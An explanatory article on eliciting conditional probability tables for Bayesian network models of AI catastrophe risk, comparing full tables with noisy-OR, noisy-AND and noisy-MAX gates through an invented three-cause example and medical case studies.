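# Eliciting Conditional Probability Tables for AI Catastrophe Risk Models

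## What is a conditional probability table, and why does it need so many numbers?

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain events and each event has a table of probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s, and doctors, engineers and ecologists have since used it to reason about diagnoses, accidents and environmental damage. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate how likely an advanced AI system is to cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system adds more risk of cyberattack than society should tolerate. Regulation adds to the interest, because developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to modelling and estimating systemic risk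 with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has yet settled what those methods are.

Conditional probability tables hold the numbers in such a model. For an AI catastrophe, nearly all of these numbers have to come from people's judgement, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of causes in the diagram. Practitioners call the structured procedure for obtaining these numbers elicitation.

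### Arrows, parents and rows

Each arrow runs from a parent event to a child event. An event can have several parents and several children, but the arrows may not form a loop. The diagram therefore cannot directly show feedback, such as defenders adapting to an attack and attackers then adapting to the defence.

A missing arrow matters as much as a drawn one because it represents a claim of conditional independence. Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the state of the third, learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, found that this condition failed while he was building a network of about 30 variables to diagnose root damage in apple trees. His expert, a plant pathologist, first treated cold stress in an orchard and reports of cold stress in the region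 as two effects of the same recorded cold spells. The expert later decided that the weather records did not fully account for the connection, and that the two were linked by whether the region had actually suffered cold stress. Henrion added that event to the diagram, and given its state, the reports carried no further information about the orchard.

Each such claim reduces the number of probabilities the model needs. A model of 30 yes-or-no events that made no such claims would need a probability for nearly every combination of the events, more than a billion in total. When the model includes these claims, each event needs only a table that covers its own parents.

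A conditional probability table has one row for each combination of the parents' states, and each row gives the probabilities of the child's states under that combination. The entries in a row add up to one, so a child that either happens or does not happen needs only one number per row. No rule of probability ties one row to another, so an expert's answer for one combination of causes does not strictly commit them to any answer for the others. This is the main source of difficulty with large tables.

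### Why the numbers come from judgement

With plenty of data, an analyst can fill a row by counting. The analyst takes the recorded cases in which the parents had that combination of states and divides the number in which the child occurred by the total. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) works through a network of cardiovascular disease whose tables are based on 205,087 health records.

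No such records exist for AI catastrophes. A row that describes, say, a highly capable system with misaligned goals and a failure of all oversight may have no past cases, so the fraction is zero divided by zero. The row in which nothing has gone wrong has many cases and no catastrophes, so counting gives a probability of exactly zero, which is too confident because a catastrophe could still happen. Nobody can check the finished model in the usual way either. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but an AI risk model is meant to help people avoid the outcomes that would test it, as Jackson and colleagues observe in their report on open problems.

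The shortage of data is worse for some risks than for others. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks must reason about attacks that have not occurred. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert guesses from 0% to almost 100% for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something close to it, and finds no precedent or close analogy that could narrow the range.

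Bayesian networks commonly rely on expert judgement. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 published networks for environmental risk, of which 18 used expert judgement without learning from data and another 41 combined the two. In *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026) list circumstances that make expert-driven networks necessary. One of these applies to AI catastrophe, where people need the model before enough observations accumulate.

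### An invented example

The following network is an invention for the purpose of illustration, and its probabilities are nobody's estimates. The child, C, is an AI catastrophe by some given date. It has three parents:

- M: a highly capable system has misaligned goals, with probability 0.2.
- U: a malicious group gets uncontrolled access to such a system, with probability 0.3.
- G: oversight and response fail, with probability 0.4.

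To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the parents as independent, although weak oversight would probably make it easier for a malicious group to get access. Three yes-or-no parents have eight combinations of states, so the table for C has eight rows. The second column below is the conditional probability table, and the other columns are used to calculate the overall probability of C.

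| Parents that are true | Probability of C in this row | Probability of this combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 | 0.000336 |
| M | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 | 0.001680 |
| U | 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.001440 |
| G | 0.002 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 | 0.000448 |
| M and U | 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 | 0.001080 |
| M and G | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056 | 0.016800 |
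| U and G | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.009600 |
| M, U and G | 0.38 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024 | 0.009120 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 0.040504 |

Because M, U and G are independent, we can find the probability of each combination by multiplication. In the row for M and G, for example, M is true (0.2), U is false (1 − 0.3 = 0.7) and G is true (0.4), so the combination has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056. Multiplying that by the table's entry, 0.30, gives the probability that this combination arises and a catastrophe follows. The eight combinations cover every case without overlap, so the probability of C is the sum of the eight products, 0.040504, or about 4.05%. Nearly nine tenths of it comes from the three rows in which oversight fails and at least one of the two dangers is present.

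The entries are easy to misread. The 0.02 in the row for M is the probability of a catastrophe when a system has misaligned goals *and* no malicious group has access *and* oversight holds. The probability of a catastrophe given only that the system has misaligned goals, whether or not the other two events occur, is 0.02868 divided by 0.2, or about 14%, which is seven times as large. Experts confuse these two quantities. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) gives the example of throat cancer, where most experts asked for the probability of the disease in a non-smoker tend to give its probability in the whole population, ignoring the fact that the person doesn't smoke.

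The same table can also be used to reason backwards. If a catastrophe has happened, the probability that a system had misaligned goals rises from 20% to about 71%, because most of the probability of C comes from rows where M is true. If investigators then learn that a malicious group had access, the probability falls to about 48%, since the catastrophe now has another possible explanation. M and U were independent beforehand, but learning that C occurred makes them dependent.

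### How fast the table grows

Drury and colleagues and Perkusich and colleagues give the same formula for the size of a table. If the child has s states and its n parents have s₁, s₂, … sₙ states, the table needs

(s − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

numbers. The product counts the rows, and s − 1 counts the entries that remain free in each row once the row has to add up to one. For C this makes (2 − 1) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One event in the cardiovascular network, anxiety, has three parents with two states and one with three, hence 24 numbers. Henrion's apple-tree network included a symptom with four levels whose three parents had two, three and three states, which comes to 3 × 18 = 54. (Some authors also count the last entry of each row, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no child.)

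Adding a yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a conditional probability table, and adding a parent with three states, such as "low, medium, high", triples it. The table below converts the counts into working time at 150 probabilities an hour, the slower end of the 150 to 200 that van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) elicited from two cancer specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*. The child has two states throughout.

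| Parents | Numbers, two-state parents | Time at 150 an hour | Numbers, three-state parents | Time at 150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 min | 9 | 4 min |
| 3 | 8 | 3 min | 27 | 11 min |
| 4 | 16 | 6 min | 81 | 32 min |
| 5 | 32 | 13 min | 243 | 1.6 hours |
| 6 | 64 | 26 min | 729 | 4.9 hours |
| 7 | 128 | 51 min | 2,187 | 15 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 1.7 hours | 6,561 | 44 hours |
| 9 | 512 | 3.4 hours | 19,683 | 131 hours |
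| 10 | 1,024 | 6.8 hours | 59,049 | 394 hours |

The last figure is close to ten working weeks of one expert's time for a single event in the network. A child with three states would double every entry. The whole of HEPAR, a medical network, required more than 3,700 numbers, according to *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013).

These times are best treated as lower bounds, because the rate leaves out the interviewers' preparation and the answers were rough first assessments. More formal procedures take much longer. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives three to four months as the usual length of a three-round study.

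An expert can mark a number on a scale about every twenty seconds, so a table with four or five yes-or-no parents takes little time to fill in. But according to the maintenance paper with the throat cancer example, experts cannot assess a table with more than three or four parents. An expert has to picture each combination of causes before judging it, and a fifth parent produces 32 combinations, each of which may differ from its neighbours in a single detail. Perkusich and colleagues add that repeated questions cause fatigue and inconsistency. The cancer specialists could recall actual patients as they worked through their rows. Someone judging the rows of an AI catastrophe table has no such cases, so the practical limit on parents is probably lower than the time needed would suggest.

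### Why a chain of premises stays small

One kind of model avoids this growth in table size. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith assigns probabilities to a series of premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true, and multiplies them. With six premises, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones, the first has no parents and the sixth has five, so the full tables have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 rows. The product uses only six of them, one from each table.

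If no premise can be true unless all the earlier ones are, every row with a false premise among the parents is zero by definition. For example, a system that nobody has built cannot be deployed, and a system that nobody has deployed cannot seize power. Experts need to estimate only one row in each table, the one in which all the earlier premises are true. Six premises therefore need six numbers, and a seventh adds one more. The probability of the conclusion is the product of these numbers. The cyberattack model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also needs few numbers, because its experts estimate the success of each step of an attack given the step before it.

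A table also needs fewer judgements when some of its rows must be zero. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a forum essay on AI risk, has a toy example in which whether artificial general intelligence is built depends on two parents, technical feasibility and incentive. Nobody can build it if it is not feasible, so two of the four rows are zero. The two rows where it is feasible still need judgement, and the essay gives them probabilities of 0.9 if there is an incentive and 0.05 if there is none.

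The saving depends on the zeros being true. In the invented example, none of the eight rows is zero, because a catastrophe can come about in several ways. To turn it into a chain that runs from misaligned goals through failed oversight to catastrophe, a modeller would have to set every row in which M or G is false to zero. The chain would then give 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.324 = 2.59%, where 0.324 is the average of the two remaining rows, weighted by the probability of U. This leaves out 1.46 percentage points of risk from other routes, mainly the one in which a malicious group gets access and oversight fails although no system has misaligned goals. Carlsmith likewise describes his own estimates as lower bounds, because a catastrophe can occur without all of his premises being true.

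## How does a noisy-OR gate fill a table from a few numbers?

A chain of premises keeps its tables small because most of their rows have to be zero. The table for C in the invented example has no such rows, and every further yes-or-no cause would double it. With a noisy-OR gate, an expert gives only one number for each cause, and a formula calculates every row in which several causes are present. Pearl introduced the gate in the 1980s. It belongs to a family of rules, called canonical models, that each produce a whole table from a few numbers. Díez and Druzdzel (2006) review them in *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering*.

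The limit of three or four parents for a table filled in directly, which Díez and Galán (2003), in *Efficient computation for the noisy MAX*, also give, is far below what many models need. Events with 10 to 15 parents are not uncommon in practice, according to the lecture slides of Drużdżel, in *"Canonical" Models*. (He is the Druzdzel of the 2006 review, whose name the English-language papers print without the Polish letters.)

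### The causal story behind the formula

In a noisy-OR gate, each parent is a possible cause of the effect. A cause that is present produces the effect unless something, called its inhibitor, blocks it. For a system with misaligned goals, the inhibitor might be that the system never gets an opportunity to act on them. Each cause has its own inhibitor, and the inhibitors work independently of one another. The effect occurs if at least one of the causes present is not blocked. The inhibitors are the noise in the gate's name, and without them it would be an ordinary logical OR.

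Antonucci, Mangili and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems by Bayesian Nets with Noisy Gates*, derive the formula by placing a hidden event between each cause and the effect. The hidden event is "this cause succeeds". It is false whenever the cause is absent. When the cause is present, it is true with the link probability p and false with probability 1 − p, which is the probability that the inhibitor works. The effect is absent only if all the hidden events are false, and since the inhibitors are independent, the probability of that is a product:

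P(effect absent) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … , with one factor for each cause that is present

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose that in the invented example M has a link probability of 0.019 and U has one of 0.009. If both are present, both inhibitors work with probability 0.981 × 0.991 = 0.972, so the two causes produce a catastrophe with probability 0.028, almost exactly the sum of 0.019 and 0.009. When link probabilities are small, the gate nearly adds them, because two causes rarely succeed at once. When they are large, both causes often succeed at once, so two causes with link probabilities of 0.8 each give 0.96, well below their sum.

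### What has to be true of the causes

This derivation assumes that the inhibitors are independent, but the causes may be correlated. Weak oversight may well make it easier for a malicious group to get hold of a system, and an arrow between G and U would represent that without changing the gate. The gate fails if the mechanisms interact, for example if one cause disables the inhibitor that usually blocks another.

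Drużdżel lists the conditions for using the gate. Each parent needs a causal mechanism that can produce the effect when the other parents are absent. These mechanisms should be independent. Any causes missing from the diagram should be independent of the ones in it.

The events also have to be causes, meaning that their presence can produce the effect. Díez (1993), in *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*, distinguishes causes from factors that merely change the effect's probability, such as a patient's sex. Sex has no "absent" state in which it does nothing. M and U fit the description of a cause fairly well, but G fits it badly. Failed oversight does little harm unless there is something dangerous to oversee, so the gate gives wrong probabilities in the rows where G is true together with M or U.

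The simplest version of the gate also requires the effect to be absent whenever all its causes are. Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, believe that this property explains much of the gate's popularity. It lets an expert think about one cause at a time, with the others absent. In their example, an interviewer asks how likely a patient is to cough if they have pneumonia and nothing else that could cause a cough. Filling in the full table would require the expert to also picture a patient with pneumonia, a cold and asthma together.

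### The leak, and two ways to ask about a cause

Most effects can occur without any of the causes a modeller listed. In the invented table, C has probability 0.001 even when M, U and G are all false. A leaky noisy-OR gate treats this probability, called the leak, as the link probability of one more cause that is always present. Antonucci and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with four options. A student with none of the relevant skills can still guess the right answer, so the leak is 1/4.

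Once there is a leak, "the probability that M alone produces C" can mean two things, and Drużdżel gives the question that goes with each. Henrion asks for the probability of C when M is present and all other modelled causes are absent. Unmodelled causes can still act, so the answer combines the link probability with the leak. Díez asks for the probability of C when M is present and all other causes, modelled and unmodelled, are absent, so the answer is the link probability itself.

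Converting one into the other takes one line. If only M is present, C fails to occur when M's inhibitor works and no unlisted cause acts. With h for the answer to Henrion's question, this means 1 − h = (1 − leak) × (1 − p), and therefore

p = (h − leak) ÷ (1 − leak).

The table's row for M alone is 0.02, which answers Henrion's question because the table holds only M, U and G fixed. The link probability is therefore (0.02 − 0.001) ÷ 0.999, or about 0.0190. The same calculation gives link probabilities of 0.0090 for U and 0.0010 for G. An answer to Henrion's question that is lower than the leak would make the link probability negative. If an expert gives such an answer, either one of the two numbers is wrong or the parent makes the effect less likely.

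The two versions also have two formulas. With link probabilities, the leak is one more factor in the product:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

With answers to Henrion's question, each factor has to be divided by 1 − leak, because every answer already contains the leak once:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × [(1 − h₁) ÷ (1 − leak)] × [(1 − h₂) ÷ (1 − leak)] × …

Both formulas give the same table. For the row in which M and U are true and G is false, the first formula gives 1 − 0.999 × 0.98098 × 0.99099 = 0.0288. The expert's entry in the invented table is 0.03, so the gate's value is about a tenth of a percentage point lower.

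Errors arise when an interviewer asks one question and the software uses the formula for the other. The next table shows the result for the invented example.

| Causes present | Correct value | Henrion's question, Díez's formula | Díez's question, Henrion's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.0200 | 0.0210 | 0.0190 |
| U | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0090 |
| G | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| M and U | 0.0288 | 0.0308 | 0.0269 |

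The third column includes the leak twice, once in the expert's answer and again in the formula, so every value is too high. The last column omits the leak from the rows with a single cause, so those values are too low. The relative error is largest for weak causes. It is only 5% for M, which is twenty times as strong as the leak, but 50% in either direction for G. In the last column, G has the same probability as the row in which nothing has gone wrong, as if failed oversight made no difference.

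When the leak is large, the difference between a link probability and the overall probability of the effect matters for strong causes too. Henrion's apple-tree network has an event for late-season growth, with a leak of 0.1. A warm autumn raises the probability of growth to 0.6, which already includes the leak. Someone who mistook the 0.6 for a link probability would compute 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64.

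An answer to Henrion's question corresponds to a row of the table. An analyst can check it against data, if there are any, because real cases always include whatever unlisted causes were present. Díez's question isolates a single mechanism, but the expert has to suppose that causes nobody has thought of are absent, which is odd to imagine for an AI catastrophe. Still, an expert who is asked what M would do "on its own" may well imagine just that, and answer Díez's question when the interviewer intended Henrion's. The wording has to make clear which question is meant.

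### When every condition is needed: noisy-AND

Some effects need several things in place at once. Antonucci and colleagues contrast two kinds of school exercise. In one, a pupil can multiply by counting on their fingers or by long multiplication, so one skill is enough and a noisy-OR gate applies. In the other, the skills complement each other, and a pupil who lacks any of them will probably fail.

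The noisy-AND gate covers the exercise that needs every skill. Each parent is a condition, and each condition has one number, the probability that its absence does *not* prevent the effect. With q for the probability of the effect when all the conditions are met, and s for each condition's number,

P(effect) = q × s₁ × s₂ × … , with one factor for each condition that is missing.

The simplest version sets q to 1. A lower q allows for failure even when every listed condition is met, which makes it the counterpart of the leak. Drużdżel points out that a noisy-AND gate is a noisy-OR gate with all the states reversed. The effect fails to occur if condition 1 or condition 2 is missing, so each missing condition is a possible cause of the failure.

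In the invented example, with U false throughout, the table gives 0.30 when M and G are both true, so q is 0.30. When M is true but oversight holds, the probability is 0.02, which is 0.30 × 0.067. When oversight fails but no system has misaligned goals, it is 0.002, or 0.30 × 0.0067. These three rows fix the gate's three numbers. The gate's value for the row in which both conditions are missing is then 0.30 × 0.067 × 0.0067, or about 0.00013. The table's value there is 0.001, which is 7.5 times higher, because C has other causes that a noisy-AND gate leaves out.

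### Effects that come in degrees: noisy-MAX

Many events vary in degree, but a yes-or-no gate can't distinguish a mild case from a severe one. Henrion proposed an extension, which later authors call noisy-MAX, and Díez defined it formally. In this model, each cause independently brings the effect to some level, and the effect ends up at the highest of these levels. The levels must be ordered from absent upward, such as absent, mild, moderate and severe.

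The calculation uses cumulative probabilities. The effect stays at or below a given level only if every cause, acting alone, would have left it at or below that level, so

P(effect ≤ level x) = P(≤ x with cause 1 alone) × P(≤ x with cause 2 alone) × …

Suppose C had three levels: no harm, a serious incident and a catastrophe. The numbers are again invented, and there is no leak. M alone gives these levels probabilities of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, and U alone gives 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. When both are present, the probability of no harm is 0.88 × 0.84 = 0.739, and the probability of at most a serious incident is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970. The difference, 0.231, is the probability of a serious incident, and the remaining 0.030 is the probability of a catastrophe.

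Taking the maximum has a consequence that matters for AI risk. As Henrion notes of his apple trees, if three disorders are each sufficient for moderate damage, the result is moderate damage. In the same way, two serious incidents that occur together can never amount to a catastrophe under this gate. A modeller who thinks they could would need another rule. (For conditions that are all needed, Díez mentions the corresponding MIN gate, in which the effect takes the lowest level.)

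### How many numbers each gate needs

A noisy-OR gate with n causes needs n link probabilities and a leak, or n + 1 numbers in total. A noisy-AND gate also needs n + 1 numbers if q is below 1. For each arrow in a noisy-MAX gate, Díez multiplies the number of cause levels by the number of effect levels, leaving out "absent" in both counts. If the cause and effect have four levels each, the arrow needs 3 × 3 = 9 numbers. A leak adds three more. The table compares these counts with those for full tables.

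| Parents | Full table, all events yes-or-no | Noisy-OR or noisy-AND | Full table, all events with four levels | Noisy-MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 192 | 30 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 3,072 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 3,145,728 | 93 |

An expert who gives 150 numbers an hour would need about four minutes to provide the 11 numbers a noisy-OR gate uses for ten yes-or-no causes, and nearly seven hours to provide all 1,024 numbers in the full table. With three causes the saving is small, and the expert could fill in all eight rows and compare them with the gate's.

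Henrion made that comparison for several tables in the apple-tree network. His expert had already assessed the probability of late-season growth for all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertiliser and a warm autumn. A gate would have needed only four of those numbers. For a warm autumn together with late pruning, the expert had said 0.9 and the gate gives 0.91. A symptom called reduced fine root hairs had a table of 18 numbers, and noisy-MAX needed 5. The largest disagreement was 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.06. Another symptom with four levels went from 54 numbers to 10, although Díez's way of counting would give 15. Henrion found the results "very similar" to the direct assessments. He was judging a diagnostic aid, where a difference of 0.15 may leave the choice of treatment unchanged. In a table of catastrophe probabilities, that difference would be larger than most of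 the entries.

### CPCS, a network of 448 events

These gates made it possible to build networks too large to fill in row by row. One example is CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation), which began in the 1980s as a program that simulated patients with liver and bile-duct disease to test medical students. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994) turned its knowledge base into a Bayesian network with 448 events and 908 arrows. They used noisy-MAX because diseases, and the bodily states between diseases and symptoms, had four levels from absent to severe.

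They report having to assess a little over 560 probabilities to complete the network. Of the 448 events, 74 were predisposing factors, which have no parents and needed prior probabilities. The rest needed a leak for each level. By comparison, a full table for a single four-level event with five four-level parents would need 3,072 numbers.

The figure of 560 somewhat understates the work involved, because it doesn't include the strengths of the arrows. The original knowledge base already held a frequency weight from 0 to 5 for each arrow, and Pradhan and colleagues converted these weights into probabilities. Medical experts had therefore done much of the elicitation years before. People who build AI risk models have no such store of judgements and would have to ask experts about every arrow. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) count CPCS among the successful applications of these gates, and cite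 a study in which noisy-OR or noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables in three real networks.

A leak stands for every cause left out of the diagram, so it must change when a cause is added or removed. Pradhan and colleagues often wanted to test one part of the CPCS network by itself, and their software, Netview, added the effects of the removed causes to the leaks. In the invented example, a modeller who deleted U would have to do the same. U is present with probability 0.3 and has a link probability of 0.009, so the new leak is 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.009) = 0.0037, nearly four times the old one. Adding a cause requires the opposite correction. If an expert gave a leak for C while thinking of accidents in general, and the modeller later adds an arrow for one particular kind of accident, the model counts that accident twice unless the leak is lowered.

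### Whether people give these numbers accurately

In an experiment published in 2004, people gave more accurate probabilities when they supplied the noisy-OR gate's numbers than when they filled in the whole table. Díez's question seemed to produce better answers than Henrion's. The result assumes that the relationship people were describing followed the noisy-OR rule, so it shows that the gate's questions are easier to answer well, but it does not show how often the rule holds.

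Maaskant and Druzdzel later ran an experiment on an extension of the noisy-OR gate that they call the DeMorgan gate, in which some parents raise the probability of the effect and others lower it. Their subjects were 24 graduate students with some training in probability. Each student played a computer game with four yes-or-no inputs and an output that was either success or failure. In each of 160 rounds, the student chose a combination of inputs and saw the outcome. The game drew each outcome at random from a DeMorgan gate whose strengths differed from student to student.

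Afterwards every student described the game in two ways, in random order, once as the full table of 16 probabilities and once as the strength and direction of each input, together with the leak. Maaskant and Druzdzel compared both descriptions with the frequencies that student had actually seen, which removes the problem that some people know more about a subject than others. They excluded one student who had apparently confused raising with lowering.

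The average distance from the observed frequencies was 0.2382 for the gate and 0.2566 for the full table, where zero would be perfect agreement. With 23 students, a difference of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14), and a second measure of distance gave a smaller gap (p ≈ 0.29). Maaskant and Druzdzel conclude that the gate is at least as accurate as the table, and that its advantage grows with the number of parents, since ten parents would need 21 questions instead of 1,024. "At least as accurate" is a little generous, because a non-significant difference in a small sample doesn't rule out that the gate is slightly worse. The design also favoured the gate, because the game used such a gate to generate its outcomes. Neither method is likely to do as well for AI catastrophe, because the students had just watched 160 outcomes and an expert on AI catastrophe has watched none.

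## When does a noisy-OR gate misstate AI risk, and what can replace it?

A noisy-OR gate gives wrong probabilities when one cause changes how strongly another acts. In the invented example, failed oversight (G) changes how strongly misaligned goals (M) and access by a malicious group (U) act.

Suppose a modeller uses one leaky noisy-OR gate for all three parents. The expert gives the leak, 0.001, and the probability of catastrophe with each cause present alone: 0.02 for M, 0.01 for U and 0.002 for G. For the row in which M and G are true, the gate gives

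1 − 0.999 × 0.98098 × 0.99900 = 0.021

The full table has 0.30 there, about fourteen times as much. Over all eight rows, the gate lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 4.05% to 0.79%. Better answers to the same four questions could not prevent this, because a noisy-OR gate can never give a probability higher than the sum of the leak and the link probabilities of the causes present. For M and G that sum is 0.001 + 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.021.

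The gate matches five of the eight rows exactly or almost exactly, but those five rows carry only about 12% of the risk.

The gate can also overstate the risk. An expert who judges each cause without assuming the other two are absent would answer 14% for M, 7% for U and 9% for G. If the modeller puts these into the same gate, the total is about 8.4%, twice the correct figure. The gate can therefore give 0.8% or 8.4% for the same beliefs, depending on how the expert understood the question.

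### Synergy, interference and inhibition

Working oversight is a large part of M's inhibitor, so the inhibitor is much weaker when G is true. M's link probability rises from 0.019 while oversight holds to 0.299 once it has failed.

Lemmer and Gossink (2004), in *Recursive noisy OR*, called causes that work together in this way synergistic, and causes that get in each other's way interfering. Anand and Downs, in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, explain that synergistic causes together make the effect more likely than the noisy-OR gate implies. Under interference, the effect is less likely than the gate implies, but each added cause still raises its probability. Under inhibition, adding a cause lowers the probability of the effect.

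When oversight holds, M alone gives a probability of 0.02, and the noisy-OR gate gives 0.0288 for M and U together. An expert's estimate for both together would indicate synergy if it were above 0.0288, interference if it were between 0.02 and 0.0288, and inhibition if it were below 0.02. The invented table has 0.03, which is slight synergy.

The expert's probability that the effect does *not* occur, divided by the gate's, measures the departure. A ratio of 1 means the gate is exactly right, and a lower ratio means synergy. The ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.971, or 0.999, for M and U. It is 0.91 for U and G, and 0.70 ÷ 0.979, or 0.72, for M and G.

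### One gate for each state of the enabling condition

The simplest repair is to stop treating G as a cause. G is an enabling condition, so the modeller builds one gate for M and U while oversight holds and another for when it has failed. The expert gives a leak and two single-cause probabilities for each gate. The two gates then calculate only the rows in which M and U are both true. For the one with failed oversight, the answers are 0.002, 0.30 and 0.10, and

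P(C given M, U and G) = 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) ÷ 0.998 = 0.369

The invented table has 0.38. The total becomes 4.02%, compared with 4.05%. The close match is weak evidence about other tables, because the invented numbers make M and U act almost independently once the state of G is fixed. An expert who thinks a malicious group would make a misaligned system far more dangerous would need another repair.

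This takes six numbers instead of eight, a small saving that grows with the number of causes. With nine causes and one enabling condition, two gates need 20 numbers and the full table needs 1,024. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of gates, so eight causes and two conditions need 4 × 9 = 36 numbers.

A simpler version needs four numbers. The modeller builds only the gate for failed oversight and asks the expert what share of those catastrophes would still happen if oversight held. If the expert bases that share on M, it is 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or 0.067, and the total is 3.9%. This amounts to a noisy-AND gate with the output of a noisy-OR gate as one condition. It assumes that oversight stops the same share of every kind of catastrophe. In the invented table, oversight cuts the risk from M by a factor of 15 and the risk from U by a factor of 10, so the assumption is only roughly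 true.

### Which parts of an AI risk argument behave like an OR

A noisy-OR gate suits separate routes to the same outcome. For example, a malicious group might get a system by stealing it, bribing an employee or downloading a version that a developer released openly. Each route can succeed without the others, and success by one does little to change the chances of another, so the gate is a reasonable way to fill the table for "a malicious group gets access". M and U are also separate routes to catastrophe, but only once the modeller has fixed the state of the oversight that guards against both.

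A noisy-OR gate does worst when the conditions are jointly necessary. In an argument like Carlsmith's, a system cannot seize power unless someone has built it, someone has deployed it and it seeks power. None of these conditions produces a catastrophe alone, so every link probability is zero and the gate returns the leak probability in every row, including the one where all the conditions hold. A noisy-AND gate fits better. In their review of ways to shrink a table, Drury and colleagues describe a simpler version with two numbers, one for the probability of the effect when every condition is met and one for its probability in all other cases.

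Safeguards often look like causes once a modeller has renamed them. "Oversight works" lowers the risk, so it doesn't fit a noisy-OR gate, while "oversight fails" raises it and seems to fit. Renaming reverses the direction of the influence but leaves the synergy in place, as G shows. If a developer has several safeguards and any one of them could stop a catastrophe, all of them must fail for it to happen, which calls for an AND gate.

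A noisy-OR gate cannot represent causes that offset one another, because adding a cause never lowers the probability it gives. For example, a successful cyberattack is more likely when attackers have a capable AI system, but the probability may fall again if defenders have one too.

### Rules that let causes interact

Lemmer and Gossink's recursive noisy-OR keeps the gate's arithmetic but also takes judgements about combinations of causes. For three causes A, B and D, the rule is

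P(A, B and D) = 1 − [(1 − P(A, B)) × (1 − P(B, D)) × (1 − P(A, D))] ÷ [(1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(D))]

Each cause appears in two of the three pairs, so dividing by the single-cause terms removes the double counting. If the expert has given no judgement for a pair, the rule calculates that pair's value from the single causes. With no pairwise judgements at all, the rule reduces to an ordinary noisy-OR gate. The formula has no leak term, so the analyst removes the leak from the expert's answers before applying the formula and restores it at the end.

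With all three pairs from the invented table, the rule gives 0.37 for M, U and G together, compared with 0.38. Adding only the judgement for M and G raises the single noisy-OR gate's total from 0.79% to 3.0%. Adding U and G as well raises it to 4.0%, and the result is then identical to the one from separate gates for each state of G. The pair M and U changes almost nothing. For ten causes, the rule needs 56 numbers if the expert judges every pair, and fewer if the expert can say in advance which pairs interact.

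The drawback is that an expert judging a pair must imagine two causes at once, which the noisy-OR gate was designed to avoid. The rule also fails under inhibition, when adding a cause lowers the probability. One of the fractions in the formula then exceeds one, and the calculated probability can become negative. Anand and Downs found this in medical records, where the fraction was 1.03 for boys who had taken certain drugs. They therefore used the ordinary noisy-OR gate to fill the rows where the rule gave impossible results.

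Their study tested the rule on predicting childhood asthma from information such as early wheezing, eczema and chest X-rays. They used the records of 11,000 children to fill the table and kept another 5,187 for testing. Most rows of the table still had no cases, and the software had put 50% in each of them. Anand and Downs replaced these values with results from the recursive rule or, in a separate version, used a noisy-OR gate throughout. They scored each version by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen child with asthma a higher risk than a randomly chosen child without it.

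| Version of the asthma table | Test records | Separate set of nearly 2,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from data, 50% in empty rows | 0.726 | 0.637 |
| Recursive noisy-OR | 0.724 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary noisy-OR | 0.697 | 0.612 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak reassurance for AI risk, because the measure depends on how a model ranks cases, not on whether its probabilities are too high or too low overall. In the invented example, the full table would score 0.92 and the single noisy-OR gate 0.88, although the gate's estimate of total risk is a fifth of the correct figure.

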